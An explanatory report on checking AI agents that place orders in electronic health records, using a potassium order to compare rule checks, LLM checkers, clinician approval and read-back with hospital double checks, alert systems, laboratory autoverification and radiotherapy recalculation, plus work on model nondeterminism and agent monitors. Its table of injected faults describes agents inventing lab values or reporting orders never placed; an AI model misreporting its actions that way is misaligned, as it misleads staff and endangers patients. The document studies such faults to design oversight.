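# Independent checks on AI systems that act on clinical and operational data

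## What is being checked, and where the check sits

An AI agent is a language model that plans a series of steps and calls software tools to carry them out. In health care, those tools connect to the electronic health record, which holds a patient's results, diagnoses, notes and orders, and to the systems that handle appointments, referrals and insurance. An agent with the right permissions can look up a blood result, order a drug, message a patient or close a follow-up task. Because language models make mistakes, hospitals and software companies check an agent's actions before they take effect or just afterwards. The check may be a few lines of ordinary code, a second language model, a person, or a procedure that inspects the record afterwards and reverses a bad change.

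### Reading and writing

Some tool calls only read data. Others, called write actions, change a record or a system. The major vendors of health record systems support FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a common standard for both, in which a GET request reads data and a POST request creates it. *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test environment by Liu, Mohiuddin, Schoeffler and colleagues, gives a fair idea of how a doctor's work divides between the two. Its agents use GET requests to look through laboratory results, vital signs, notes and existing orders, and POST requests to create medication orders, referrals, diagnostic tests, appointments and messages to patients.

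Suppose a model tells a doctor that a patient needs ten times the usual dose of a drug. The doctor may well spot the mistake, and the patient is unaffected until she acts on the advice. If an agent orders that dose itself, the mistake enters the record and looks like any other order. The pharmacist who prepares the drug, the nurse who gives it and the doctor on the next shift all have reason to treat it as somebody's considered decision.

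*Agentic Safety and Guardrails* (2026), a chapter on governing AI in academic medical centres, treats the delay between an action and its discovery as the variable that matters for safety. Its example is prior authorization, the approval an insurer must give before it will pay for a treatment. When an agent submits a mistaken request, the request is in the insurer's system before anyone at the hospital reviews it. Chains of agents make this worse because each agent treats the previous one's output as fact.

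The difference between wrong answers and wrong actions isn't absolute. Doctors sometimes follow bad advice, and a wrong order does no harm if a pharmacist cancels it within minutes. The chapter allows review after the fact, provided staff can easily reverse the action, there are too many actions to approve one by one, and some mechanism reliably flags unusual ones in time.

### A potassium order

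A single order for potassium shows what a check has to deal with. The heart needs the level of this salt in the blood to stay within a narrow range, and hospital staff routinely replace it when it runs low. The order comes from MedAgentBench, a simulated health record in which researchers test agents. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) describes a set-up with 300 physician-written tasks, 100 de-identified patients and 785,207 FHIR records. An agent has up to eight rounds per task, and in each round it sends a GET request, sends a POST request or finishes. The benchmark grades retrieval tasks against reference answers and grades orders by applying rules to the POST requests.

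For potassium, MedAgentBench gives the agent a dosing rule. For every 0.1 mEq/L by which the latest result falls below 3.5, the agent should order 10 mEq of potassium by mouth. (A milliequivalent, mEq, measures the amount of a dissolved salt by its electric charge.) If K is the result, the dose is

dose in mEq = 10 × (3.5 − K) / 0.1

so a result of 3.1 calls for 40 mEq, and a result of 3.5 or more calls for no order at all. In simplified form, the agent's two requests look like this:

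```
GET /Observation?patient=P001&code=K&_sort=-date&_count=1

    returned:    potassium 3.1 mEq/L
    collected:   today, 06:10

POST /MedicationRequest

    status:      active
    intent:      order
    patient:     P001
    medication:  potassium chloride, oral
    dose:        40 mEq
```

The MedAgentBench formula is a benchmark's rule, not medical advice. *Don't stop the heart*, a preprint on language models and potassium dosing, argues that a single rule misses the clinical complexity of the task, in which small errors can cause lethal disturbances of heart rhythm. A panel of clinicians wrote dosing principles and 20 cases that required decisions about the target level, the route, the timing of repeat tests and other treatments, as well as the dose. The 54 outside clinicians who reviewed the material agreed at least somewhat with the recommended management in only 66.8% of the cases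 evaluated. So even a check that enforced the formula perfectly would be enforcing a rule that many clinicians would want to adjust for the individual patient. The formula is useful here because it gives the example a definite right answer.

The POST is a cut-down version of a real format. *Medicationrequest0322.json*, a sample file from HL7, which publishes FHIR, sets out a potassium chloride infusion in full. The format offers little protection. According to *medication request*, a documentation page for one FHIR interface, a caller creating an order needs a permitted role and must supply a status, an intent, a medication and a valid patient. The wrong patient meets that last requirement as long as the patient is real. The same page lists "draft" as a possible status and "proposal" as a possible intent, so a hospital could let its agent file suggestions for a clinician to turn into active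 orders.

The action boundary is the point between a proposed write action and its execution. In the example, it falls after the agent composes the POST and before the server acts on it. The verification layer is the set of components, separate from the agent, that accept, block or escalate write actions at that boundary or confirm their results afterwards.

### What can go wrong with the order

A trajectory is the full record of an agent's tool calls, the system's responses and the agent's final answer. Ghafouri copied correct MedAgentBench trajectories and put one known fault into each copy, a method called fault injection, to test whether other models would detect it. Most of the errors below come from her list. The stale result error comes from *Agentic Safety and Guardrails*, which warns that an agent's information about a patient may be minutes or hours old.

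| Error | In the potassium order | Evidence that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | The agent reads P001's result and orders for P010 | The original task, beside the patient number in each request |
| Wrong dose | 400 mEq in place of 40 | The laboratory result and the dosing rule |
| Wrong unit | 40 mg in place of 40 mEq, which is only about half a milliequivalent of potassium chloride | The unit field and the dosing rule |
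| Stale result | The 3.1 is yesterday's, and a newer sample shows 4.0 | A fresh query to the record |
| Skipped laboratory check | The agent sends the POST without any GET | The sequence of tool calls |
| Invented value | The server returned 3.1 and the agent reports 2.9 | The server's own response |
| Order never placed | The agent reports a 40 mEq order and sent no POST | The tool calls, or the record itself |

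Ghafouri also lists orders with a valid code for the wrong drug or test, and decisions that contradict the laboratory result, such as ordering potassium for a patient whose level is normal or not ordering it for a patient whose level is low.

Most of these errors don't show in the agent's final answer. In Ghafouri's collection, every dose or unit error and every skipped laboratory check left the final answer exactly as it was in the correct version. A checker that receives only the final answer therefore receives the same input in both cases. In Ghafouri's formal statement, τ₀ is the correct trajectory, τ is the faulty one, and V is the part that the checker receives. If V(τ) = V(τ₀), the checker is exactly as likely to raise an alarm in one case as in the other. No improvement in the model behind the checker will change that, so anyone assessing a checker needs to know what it receives before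 asking how capable it is.

### Four places for a check

The least resource-intensive check is a deterministic rule that runs before the action, written in ordinary code that always gives the same verdict on the same input. A rule can compare the patient number in the GET with the one in the POST, recompute the dose, and refuse a result older than some limit, though not every safety requirement can be written as code. If the rule takes the potassium value from the agent's own message, it will accept an invented 2.9 and approve 60 mEq. It can catch the error by sending its own GET, which returns 3.1, a value that dose doesn't fit. This second design is more independent, meaning that the check's mistakes are less tied to the agent's.

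A second language model can also review the proposed order. Papers call such a model a judge, a verifier or a neural guardrail, but "LLM checker" is plainer. It can use information that no rule covers, such as a free-text note that the patient's kidneys are failing, which makes extra potassium dangerous. Its verdict is less predictable than a rule's, because a language model can produce different outputs from the same input. What it can find depends on what the hospital passes to it. If it receives only the agent's tool calls, it can detect that the agent skipped the laboratory check, but it also needs the server's responses to check a value the agent reported.

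A clinician who reviews the order sees whatever the approval screen shows her, and she may also have information that no software has. For example, she may have just left the bedside and seen the patient vomiting, which makes an oral drug pointless. But her attention is limited, and *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* questions whether approving an order in under five seconds is meaningful oversight. The chapter recommends that the screen show the agent's reasoning as well as the order, and that the hospital track how often reviewers overrule the agent.

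The remaining place for a check is after the action. A program retrieves the stored order with a new GET and compares it with what the agent meant to place. This read-back comes too late to stop the server from accepting a bad order, though staff may still cancel it before a nurse gives the drug. It also does little to show whether the order was right, since a mistaken 400 mEq is read back as 400 mEq. But it can catch a missing order, which all the checks at the action boundary miss because they run only when there is an action. If the agent never sends the POST but reports that it did, the rule, the LLM checker and the clinician have nothing to review, and the patient's potassium stays low while the staff believe that somebody has dealt with it.

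Only some test environments can exercise this last check. Ghafouri notes that the MedAgentBench server acknowledges POST requests without saving them, so a read-back would find nothing even after a correct order. *PhysicianBench* runs on a persistent database, which makes the comparison possible in principle. The models in Ghafouri's study judge finished trajectories, whereas a check at the action boundary has only the steps up to the proposed order and must return a decision while the patient waits.

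Hospitals can combine these checks and vary them with the risk of the action. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* proposes a sequence in which the agent first gathers information with read-only access, a guardrail then tests whether its plan is plausible, and a risk tier determines whether a person must approve the result before execution. An audit log follows, with an automatic pause if something looks abnormal. In the chapter's illustrative table, reading the record needs no human approval, and routing a message may not need it either. A draft message to a patient needs a clinician's sign-off, and a medication-list change or a clinical order needs explicit approval every time. The potassium order would therefore need explicit approval.

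### Accept, block, revise, escalate

A check at the action boundary can return four verdicts: accept, block, revise or escalate. Accepting lets the action go ahead as proposed, and blocking stops it. Revising sends it back to the agent with a reason, such as "the dose doesn't match the latest result", after which the agent may propose a new order that has to pass the check again. Some designs let the checker correct the order itself, but the corrected order then needs checking too, because the checker wrote it. Escalating holds the action and hands the decision to a person.

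A check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance lets a wrong action through, such as the 400 mEq order. A false block stops a correct order and can leave a patient with low potassium waiting for treatment. Block precision is the share of blocked actions that were wrong. If a check stops 20 orders and 5 of them were faulty, its block precision is 25%. A check that blocks everything never makes a false acceptance, but a ward could not run with it because no correct order would get through.

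### What agents in hospitals do today

Few hospital agents place orders on their own. Health system executives told Becker's Hospital Review, in an article from early 2026 or before, that most of their agents did administrative work. At Intermountain Health, a system of 33 hospitals, one agent had sorted more than 150,000 computer-support incidents in five months, and call-centre agents cancelled, rescheduled and confirmed appointments. Those appointment changes also write to an operational database. For high-stakes clinical work, an executive at Northwestern Medicine said the field was "still in the first inning", and Mass General Brigham had not broadly deployed autonomous clinical agents. *Clinical AI agents* (Ardic, 2026), a review published in November, found that research consisted mostly of technical validation and proofs of concept, with relatively little prospective evaluation in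 routine care.

The record vendors have moved closer to letting AI act on records, mostly with a person still involved before it does. *Agentic Safety and Guardrails* describes an Epic tool that queries clinical data and fills in order sets in advance. TechTarget's *Oracle Health expands Clinical AI Agent to nurses* reports that hospital nurses can now complete structured chart entries by voice, with the software writing what the nurse supplies. Diaz's *Epic explores AI agents for routine visits* reported in October 2026 that Epic was looking into such agents, which is still some way from deploying them. OpenAI's plugin for Epic records gives ChatGPT read-only access and leaves final decisions to the clinician.

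Computer-use agents operate ordinary software by clicking and typing, as a member of staff would. OpenAI's *Advancing computer-use agents for healthcare teams* (2026), published on 16 November, describes work with Abridge, Ambience, Cigna Healthcare and CVS Health on authorization requests, referrals, discharge planning and outreach between visits. Customers can configure approvals, limit the agents' access and keep audit logs. *CVS Health, Cigna and Abridge collaborating with OpenAI to test computer-use agents* (Landi, 2026) presents the collaboration as a test. Such an agent may never compose a FHIR request. Its write action may be a click on a "submit" button, which a rule that inspects the fields of a POST cannot check.

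The clearest cases of AI systems that issue prescriptions are outside hospitals, in Utah. State and federal law don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, according to the Associated Press in *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but Utah officials waived the requirements and the federal drug regulator signalled that it would not intervene. Since January 2026 a system from the company Doctronic has handled renewals of 192 drugs that a doctor had already prescribed. According to ICT&health's *AI schrijft zelfstandig herhaalmedicatie voor*, a doctor must review the first 250 decisions in each drug category before the system may act alone, and the system still refers uncertain cases to a doctor after that.

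In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that every proposed renewal still needed a doctor's approval. The system had recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations. They therefore disagreed with a recommended renewal in six to seven of every hundred cases, and without the check those prescriptions would have gone to a pharmacy. In the other 28% of cases, the system first requested more information, such as a laboratory test, and the doctors thought it too cautious in 31% of those. A disagreement doesn't prove an error, and the figures come from a limited number of cases reported by doctors inside the programme.

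A newer Utah pilot moves the physician's check from before a prescription is sent to afterward, on a fixed schedule. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes Nolla Health's app, which began issuing first-time prescriptions for eight acne creams and gels on 5 October. Until 100 patients have been treated, a physician must check each prescription before the app sends it. For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions unaided and a physician reviews them weekly. After that, a physician reviews a monthly sample of at least 10%, so up to 90% of prescriptions may reach a pharmacy without a doctor ever reading them.

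## What existing second checks in medicine have achieved

Hospitals were double-checking risky steps long before they had AI agents. Two nurses check a drug before one of them gives it, ordering software warns doctors about dangerous prescriptions, laboratory software selects which results can go out without a person reading them, and a second program recalculates the dose in a radiotherapy plan. These checks use people, fixed rules and separate calculations, which are most of the means a hospital has for checking an agent. The nurses' double check is probably the most familiar, but the evidence for it is weak.

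### Two nurses checking a drug

Nurses do the double check just before a drug reaches the patient. One nurse reads the prescription, takes out the drug, works out how much to draw up and prepares it. A second nurse then checks the patient, drug, dose, route and time, and the first gives the drug only if the second agrees. *Double-checking in the safe administration of medicines* (Halligan, Shamsan and Wilson, 2026) analysed the policies of 82 English hospital trusts. All 82 required a double check for at least some controlled drugs, such as opioids, while 78% required one for every medicine given to children and 77% for intravenous drugs.

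Double checks are meant to catch errors because two people seldom make the same slip, but this holds only if the second nurse does her own work. The NHS Specialist Pharmacy Service defines an independent double check as one in which each person compares the drug with the instruction without knowing what the other found. In a primed check, the first nurse passes on information that shapes what the second expects to see, as in "This is 40 mEq of potassium for bed six, can you check it?" For an independent check, she would hand over the prescription and the prepared drug and ask her colleague to work out what they were. A hospital medication safety officer in Halligan's survey complained that nurses ask "can you check this morphine?" when they should ask "what is this?" A nurse who expects morphine is more likely to see it, a tendency psychologists call confirmation bias.

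Koyama and colleagues' systematic review, *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020), found 13 studies and rated three of them as good. Of those three, one linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no significant link, and one measured only how often nurses did the check. None of the 13 measured harm to patients. The reviewers concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show that two checkers are better than one.

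The most favourable of the good studies comes from a Finnish hospital. Observers watched nurses give 1,058 doses to 122 patients and compared what they saw with the patients' records. The odds of an error were 56% lower when nurses double-checked (odds ratio 0.44, 95% confidence interval 0.27 to 0.72). But nobody assigned the checks at random, so nurses who made time for a second check may also have prepared the drug more carefully.

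A randomized trial published in 1992 covered 129,234 doses given over 46 weeks in three wards of an Australian geriatric unit. Two of the wards switched between single and double checks, in opposite orders. The researchers recorded 2.98 errors per 1,000 doses with one checker and 2.12 with two. At that rate, nurses would have to double-check about 1,160 doses to prevent one recorded error, and the researchers doubted that the difference mattered clinically. They counted errors from charts and voluntary incident reports, which miss most mistakes. Koyama and colleagues cite studies that found errors in 20% to 25% of doses, around 70 to 100 times the rate in this trial. The comparison is rough because the wards and drugs differ, but the trial clearly counted only a small share of the errors. Error rates also fell in all three wards during the study, perhaps because staff knew that the researchers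 were counting errors.

A trial of 5,238 insulin injections had a worse flaw, because the researchers counted errors from anonymous self-reports in the double-check group and from chart reviews in the other group. Nurses who double-checked could therefore appear to make fewer errors by not reporting them. Even with this bias in its favor, the apparent benefit of double-checking was no longer statistically significant once the analysis accounted for some nurses giving many of the injections.

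*Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* shows how hard such numbers are to interpret. Machado, Henrique and colleagues (2024) examined 452 prescriptions in a Brazilian hospital. Nurses missed doses on 11 of the 260 prescriptions that they had double-checked (4%) and on 27 of the other 192 (14%). That is a 70% reduction, although the researchers describe it as 30% because the ratio of the two rates is 0.30. But they counted a dose as missed when the nursing record didn't show or explain what had happened to it, and they identified a double check from a nurse's note and stamp on the prescription. A nurse who keeps careful records would therefore appear to double-check more and miss fewer doses, even if the second check did nothing.

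### Comparing, calculating and judging

In a simulation with 43 pairs of nurses, researchers planted one wrong drug and one wrong dose. All the pairs in the double-check group found the wrong drug, compared with 54% in the single-check group. The wrong dose was found by 33% of the double-check group and 9% of the single-check group, so two-thirds of the double-checkers would still have given it. The study was small, and the two groups handled different drugs, insulin and midazolam, which may have made one group more cautious than the other.

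In *What are we doing when we double check?*, Pfeiffer, Zimmermann and Schwappach (2020) convincingly explain the gap between the two errors. They define a check as a comparison of information from two sources, such as a prescription and the label on a bag. A nurse can find a wrong vial this way, but to find the wrong dose in the simulation, she had to realise from her own knowledge that the prescription was wrong, which they call a plausibility review. They also distinguish checking from calculating, which produces new information that someone can compare with the original answer.

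Checking the potassium order from MedAgentBench involves all three activities. The comparison is matching the patient number in the order to the one in the task. The calculation is working out the 40 mEq dose from a potassium result of 3.1. The plausibility review is noticing that potassium is a bad idea for a patient with failing kidneys.

Independence means something different for each kind of check. A second person who calculates a dose without seeing the first answer provides a real test of it. Someone comparing two labels has to read one first, which primes them for the other. Pfeiffer and colleagues therefore think that full independence is impossible for comparisons, though a hospital can reduce the bias, for instance by having staff read the digits of an infusion rate from right to left. A plausibility review depends on a knowledgeable person having the time and quiet to think. The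 group doubts that people can switch easily between mechanical comparison and this kind of thinking, and cites a study in which a checklist question meant to prompt critical thought didn't help nurses find clinical errors.

### What nurses do in practice

The studies might show better results if nurses carried out independent checks reliably. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of whether nurses follow the procedure and why they often don't. In one Australian children's hospital, researchers observed 3,563 doses for which policy required an independent double check. Nurses did an independent check for 1.0% of these and a primed check for 92.5%, and the remaining 6.5% got an incomplete check or none. An audit that looked only for a second signature would have counted most of these doses as compliant.

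Nurses also skip the parts where independence would help most. In a British children's hospital, they completed 11 of the 15 steps at least 90% of the time but independently checked the dose calculation only 30% of the time. Zhao and colleagues attribute most of the failures to interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded medicine rooms and the lack of a free colleague. Nurses also judge the risk for themselves. They are less likely to check when they know the patient or the drug well, and more likely to when they lack confidence in the colleague involved. Junior nurses may not want to challenge senior ones.

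*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety* (Sutherland, Phipps and colleagues, 2024) describes these conditions from 230 hours of observation on three English children's wards. The rooms meant for preparing medicines were too small and often had no suitable computer, so nurses prepared most drugs at the nurses' station, amid alarms, doorbells and questions from parents.

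Hospital policies give staff little guidance on second checks. Of the 82 policies that Halligan and colleagues analysed, 63% called for an independent check, but only 26% included any detail on how to do one or why independence matters. The checks are also expensive. Halligan and colleagues cite an estimate from a 340-bed Australian hospital, where each check took the second nurse 6.4 minutes on average, adding up to 133 nurse-hours a day and about £1.3 million a year across the hospital.

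In a training exercise in Lausanne, described in *Opioid Room of Horrors*, Hannou, Nicorici and colleagues (2025) asked 86 pairs of nurses, healthcare assistants and doctors to prepare morphine and give it to a mannequin. The hospital already required an independent double check for opioids, but the median pair did only one of the seven items that assessors scored: checking the patient, drug, dose, route and time, speaking aloud, and going back to the original prescription and drug.

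The scenario contained four planted errors, and between 55% and 63% of the pairs found each one. The pairs seem to have concentrated on the wrong check. Almost half double-checked the dose, though 95% of pairs drew up the right volume anyway. Only 24% double-checked the patient's identity, and 40% of pairs missed that the name on the wristband didn't match the record. Doctors found the documented opioid allergy more often than nurses and assistants (75% against 47%), but less often noticed that the drug had expired (46% against 69%). These results suggest that a second checker with different training is worth trying. No pair combined a doctor with a nurse, however, so the exercise didn't test whether a mixed pair would find more errors.

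Nurses nevertheless trust double-checking. Schwappach, Taxis and Pfeiffer (2018) surveyed 274 nurses in three Swiss hospitals for *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, and 92% thought the extra safety justified the resources. Yet 28% called the check a superficial routine, and 45% agreed that both checkers sometimes make the same mistake. Only 15% said they sometimes relied too much on the second person, but 30% thought some of their colleagues did. A second check may make the first person less careful, and could then improve safety less than its detection rate suggests.

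### Warnings when a doctor places an order

Electronic ordering systems check prescriptions with deterministic rules. When a doctor enters a drug, the software compares the dose, the patient's allergies and the other drugs on the record with tables of limits and known interactions. If it finds a problem, it displays a warning before the order goes through. The doctor can then cancel the order, change it, or override the warning, often with a reason. The software applies the same rules to every order, but it usually leaves the decision to the doctor who proposed the order and already believes it is right.

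*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* cites earlier research linking medication alert systems to reductions in medication errors of as much as 81% among hospital inpatients. The article also cites override rates above 90% and describes how they result from what clinicians call alert fatigue. Doctors see so many unnecessary warnings that they begin to dismiss warnings by habit, including important ones.

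*Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* illustrates the problem with figures from one large academic medical centre. After the centre introduced a comprehensive set of alerts, its doctors received an average of 48 per admission, and a later review judged 92% of them clinically insignificant. That is a block precision of roughly 8%, or about four useful warnings among 48. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with more selective criteria, which cut the number of alerts by 75%. If the redesign kept all four useful warnings, they would now be among 12, and a doctor would have much more reason to read each one.

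Override rates can overstate how often doctors ignore warnings, though. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) reports that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction warnings in 2020. The most common reasons they gave were that they would monitor the patient as recommended (33%) or adjust the dose as recommended (27%). If those answers were sincere, many of the overridden warnings did change the patient's care. But doctors may have picked whichever answer closed the window quickest, and the override count can't separate the two.

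In some settings, doctors override only a minority of alerts. *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems* reports override rates of 22% in the emergency room, 26% among inpatients and 29% among outpatients, based on a sample of 46,212 medication alerts from Saudi Arabia. The most common alerts concerned maximum single doses and severe drug interactions, which may be harder to dismiss than a warning about a minor interaction.

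*Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a narrower set of warnings, about anti-inflammatory drugs for patients whose genes make them slow to break those drugs down. Doctors accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%, and the yearly rate stayed between 60% and 66% from 2020 to 2024, with no sign of growing alert fatigue. Most overrides involved patients who had taken such a drug before. Doctors accepted 96% of the 949 alerts for patients who had not. They seem to have overridden alerts mainly when they had information that weakened the warning.

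Override rates cover only the warnings that appear. To measure how often the software misses dangerous orders, a hospital can create fictitious patients in its ordering system, enter orders that pharmacists know to be harmful, and calculate the share that produces no warning. This share is the software's false acceptance rate on those orders. The method is similar to planting errors in an agent's trajectory. The hospital also needs to enter harmless orders to count false alarms.

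### Releasing laboratory results without a person

A large laboratory produces too many results for staff to read each one before it goes to the ward. With autoverification, software releases the routine results and holds the others for a person. It first looks for problems that the analyser has reported, such as a failed quality control or a damaged sample. (Red blood cells that burst in the tube release potassium and push the reading up.) It then applies range limits, which hold any value that is extreme enough to be dangerous or implausible. Finally, a delta check compares the result with the patient's previous one. If x is the new value, p the previous value and D the largest change that the laboratory allows, the software holds the result when

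|x − p| > D

The delta check is especially useful because it uses evidence from outside the current sample. A potassium of 5.4 may be unremarkable on its own but suspicious in a patient who had 3.2 that morning.

The software can miss a mislabelled tube. Suppose patient P001 had a potassium of 4.0 yesterday and the laboratory allows a change of up to 1.0. Someone then puts P001's label on another patient's blood, which has a potassium of 3.1. The difference is 0.9, so the software releases the result. The ordering agent reads 3.1 and proposes 40 mEq of potassium for a patient who needs none. A rule that sends its own GET request is independent of the agent's mistakes, but it reads the same wrong result and approves the order.

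A delta check is more likely to catch a swapped sample when the measurement differs widely between people but stays steady in each person, as average red blood cell volume does. It cannot check a patient's first result. It also holds back correct results when a patient's blood really has changed, for instance after dialysis, which removes potassium. A laboratory can tighten D to find more swapped samples, but its staff must then review more correct results. It can also loosen the limits to raise its release rate, the share of results that go out automatically. A high release rate therefore measures saved labour, and only a test with deliberately swapped samples would show how many errors get through.

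### Recalculating a radiotherapy dose

Radiotherapy departments use a check that comes much closer to Pfeiffer's independent calculation. A planning system takes a scan of the patient, the outlines that a doctor has drawn around the tumour and nearby organs, and the settings of the radiation beams, and it calculates the dose that each part of the body will receive. The department then exports the plan to a second program. This program has its own algorithm and, ideally, its own description of the treatment machine, and it calculates the dose again without using the first answer. A physicist looks at the percentage difference:

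difference = 100 × (second dose − planned dose) / planned dose

If the plan gives 2.00 gray (the unit of absorbed radiation dose) at some point and the second program gives 2.02, the difference is 1%. Two sound algorithms rarely agree exactly because they simplify the physics in different ways, so the department sets a tolerance and investigates any difference beyond it. If the second program gave 2.30, 15% above the plan's figure, the department would hold the plan until someone explained the difference.

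The recalculation can expose a fault in the first algorithm or in the data that describes the machine, but it doesn't show what the machine will deliver. To check that, staff can run the plan on a phantom, a block of material with radiation detectors in or around it, and compare the readings with the predicted dose. This can reveal a badly positioned part or a machine that delivers too much radiation, which no calculation from the plan file would find. But a phantom is usually much simpler than a human body, so it may not reveal that an algorithm calculates dose badly in lung or bone, whereas the recalculation can use the patient's own scan.

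Neither method helps if the doctor has outlined the wrong area or prescribed the wrong dose, because both test only whether the numbers follow from the plan's purpose. If the department copied the same faulty machine data into both programs, both will calculate the same wrong dose.

### Conditions for a useful second check

Barcode scanning at the bedside automates part of the nurses' check. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and the drug, and software compares both with the prescription in the record. In one of the studies that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, Dutch nurses reported that such a system completed five of the seven checking steps. Koyama and colleagues describe observations in 12 American rural hospitals, where 9 of 10 errors reached the patient despite a double check, 16 of 23 with a single check, and 4 of 12 with barcodes. These numbers are very small, and other studies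 have found that nurses work around the scanners when scanning is inconvenient. A lower rate with barcodes is still plausible, because what the first nurse says about the drug can't influence the scanner's result.

This kind of check also needs precise values to compare. A program can tell whether two wristband numbers, drug codes, laboratory values or beam settings match or differ by too much. It is much harder for a program to check a nurse's free-text note about why she changed a dose. An agent's order suits this kind of check fairly well when it arrives as a FHIR request, with separate fields for the patient, the drug and the amount.

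The source of the comparison matters as much as its precision. The second radiotherapy program and the delta check use a calculation or measurement that the first step didn't produce, while a nurse primed with her colleague's answer relies mostly on that answer. For an agent's potassium order, the equivalent is a rule that fetches the latest result itself and recalculates the dose. As the mislabelled tube shows, that rule can still fail if it and the agent rely on the same faulty source.

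Even a check with good inputs works only if people act on its alarms. The alert system that produced 48 warnings per admission had access to structured orders and patient records, but it failed because about 44 of those warnings were useless. Clinicians will probably learn to dismiss a check on an agent too if it interrupts them that often for nothing.

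## How variable AI outputs break checks built for fixed rules

Barcode scanners, delta checks and dose recalculations all work alongside predictable software. Their designers can usually assume that the same input gives the same output, that engineers can list the likely failures in advance, that a well-formed message is probably correct, and that the software changes only when someone releases a new version. AI agents weaken all four assumptions. Other industries enforce some of these assumptions by regulation. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point out that American aviation rules require flight-critical software to run deterministically, and that the nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail.

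### The same input gives the same output

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score zᵢ for each possible next token i, and the software then usually draws one at random with probability

P(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose an agent is writing the dose in the potassium order, "40" scores 2 points more than "60", and no other token scores high enough to matter. At a temperature of 1, the agent writes 60 in 12% of runs. At 0.5, it does so in 1.8%. At 0, the software skips the draw and takes the highest-scoring token, so the dose should be 40 every time.

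Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't guarantee identical outputs in practice. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a technical article published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, attributes most of the remaining variation to how servers group requests. Computers round the results of additions, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. A server handles many customers' requests in one batch, and the batch size affects the order in which the processors add numbers. The differences are tiny, but they can reverse the ranking of two tokens with nearly equal scores, and the token the model picks affects everything it writes afterwards. An agent could therefore write different orders from the same input depending on how busy other customers are keeping the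 server.

Thinking Machines asked a large open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the company changed the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, all 1,000 answers were the same. The change slowed a separate test with a smaller model from 26 seconds to 55, or 42 after optimization. A hospital that runs its own model could accept the slowdown, but one that rents a model over the internet depends on its provider to make the change. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of the processors also affect outputs, especially in reasoning models, where an early rounding difference can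 lead to a different chain of thought.

The input also changes more often than it seems to. A dosing rule uses only the potassium result from the record, but an agent may also read a nurse's new note or an earlier message, or read the results in a different order, and any of these can change what it writes. Rabanser and colleagues gave agents five paraphrases of each task and found that some models' success rates depended noticeably on the wording, although most models handled failed tool calls well.

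### How much agents vary

Rabanser and colleagues also ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks came from a general research benchmark and a simulated airline service desk, where agents issue refunds and change bookings. Temperature was 0 for every model that allowed the setting. If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its consistency on that task is

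consistency = (2p − 1)²

An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1 for consistency, as does one that fails all five. An agent that succeeds four times scores 0.36, and one that succeeds three times scores 0.04. Consistency remained low across all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task.

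Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Two identical temperature-0 runs of GPT-4o-mini, a small and now old OpenAI model, differed on about 15% of right-or-wrong labels. The model solved only about a third of the tasks, which left much room for disagreement. By contrast, two runs of an agent that is right 99% of the time can disagree on at most 2% of tasks.

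Average scores can hide this variation. *MemCode* (2026), a paper on memory for AI agents, reports six temperature-0 runs of the same GPT-4o-mini on 1,540 questions. Overall accuracy varied by only 0.84 percentage points, or 13 questions. But two runs could disagree on 150 of 1,000 tasks and still have identical scores, if each was right on 75 of those 150. A steady average is good enough for comparing models, but a ward can't use it to predict whether the agent would order the same dose for the same patient tomorrow.

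Repeated scores on a single question can mislead in the same way. *ClinSeekAgent* (2026) tested an agent that searches patient records by running each question five times. Depending on the test condition, all five answers were identical for 29.7% to 74.9% of questions. Identical scores were more common, at 70.5% to 84.5%, because an agent can be wrong in a different way each time and still score zero. *Same Patient, Different Order* (2026) therefore argues that benchmarks for clinical actions should rerun each case and compare the orders themselves as well as the verdicts on them.

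### Engineers can list the failures in advance

Laboratory software has rules for known problems, such as burst blood cells. Gurram built a monitor for AI agents on the same principle. One rule withholds an agent's answer after a second malformed or failed tool call, and another withholds any answer that contains a number no tool returned.

When both rules were tested on 600 tasks with GPT-4o-mini, the monitor withheld a third of the answers, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. Withholding the same number of answers at random would have cut it to 37.1%, so the rules contributed only about 4 of the 23 points. Even that advantage disappeared under a stricter scoring method, which compared the withheld answers with an unmonitored run. The unmonitored run had got 100 of the 186 withheld tasks wrong, a block precision of 54%, while random withholding would have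 caught about 130 wrong answers. Some of the shortfall may come from comparing two separate runs, but these figures give no evidence that the monitor could pick out wrong answers.

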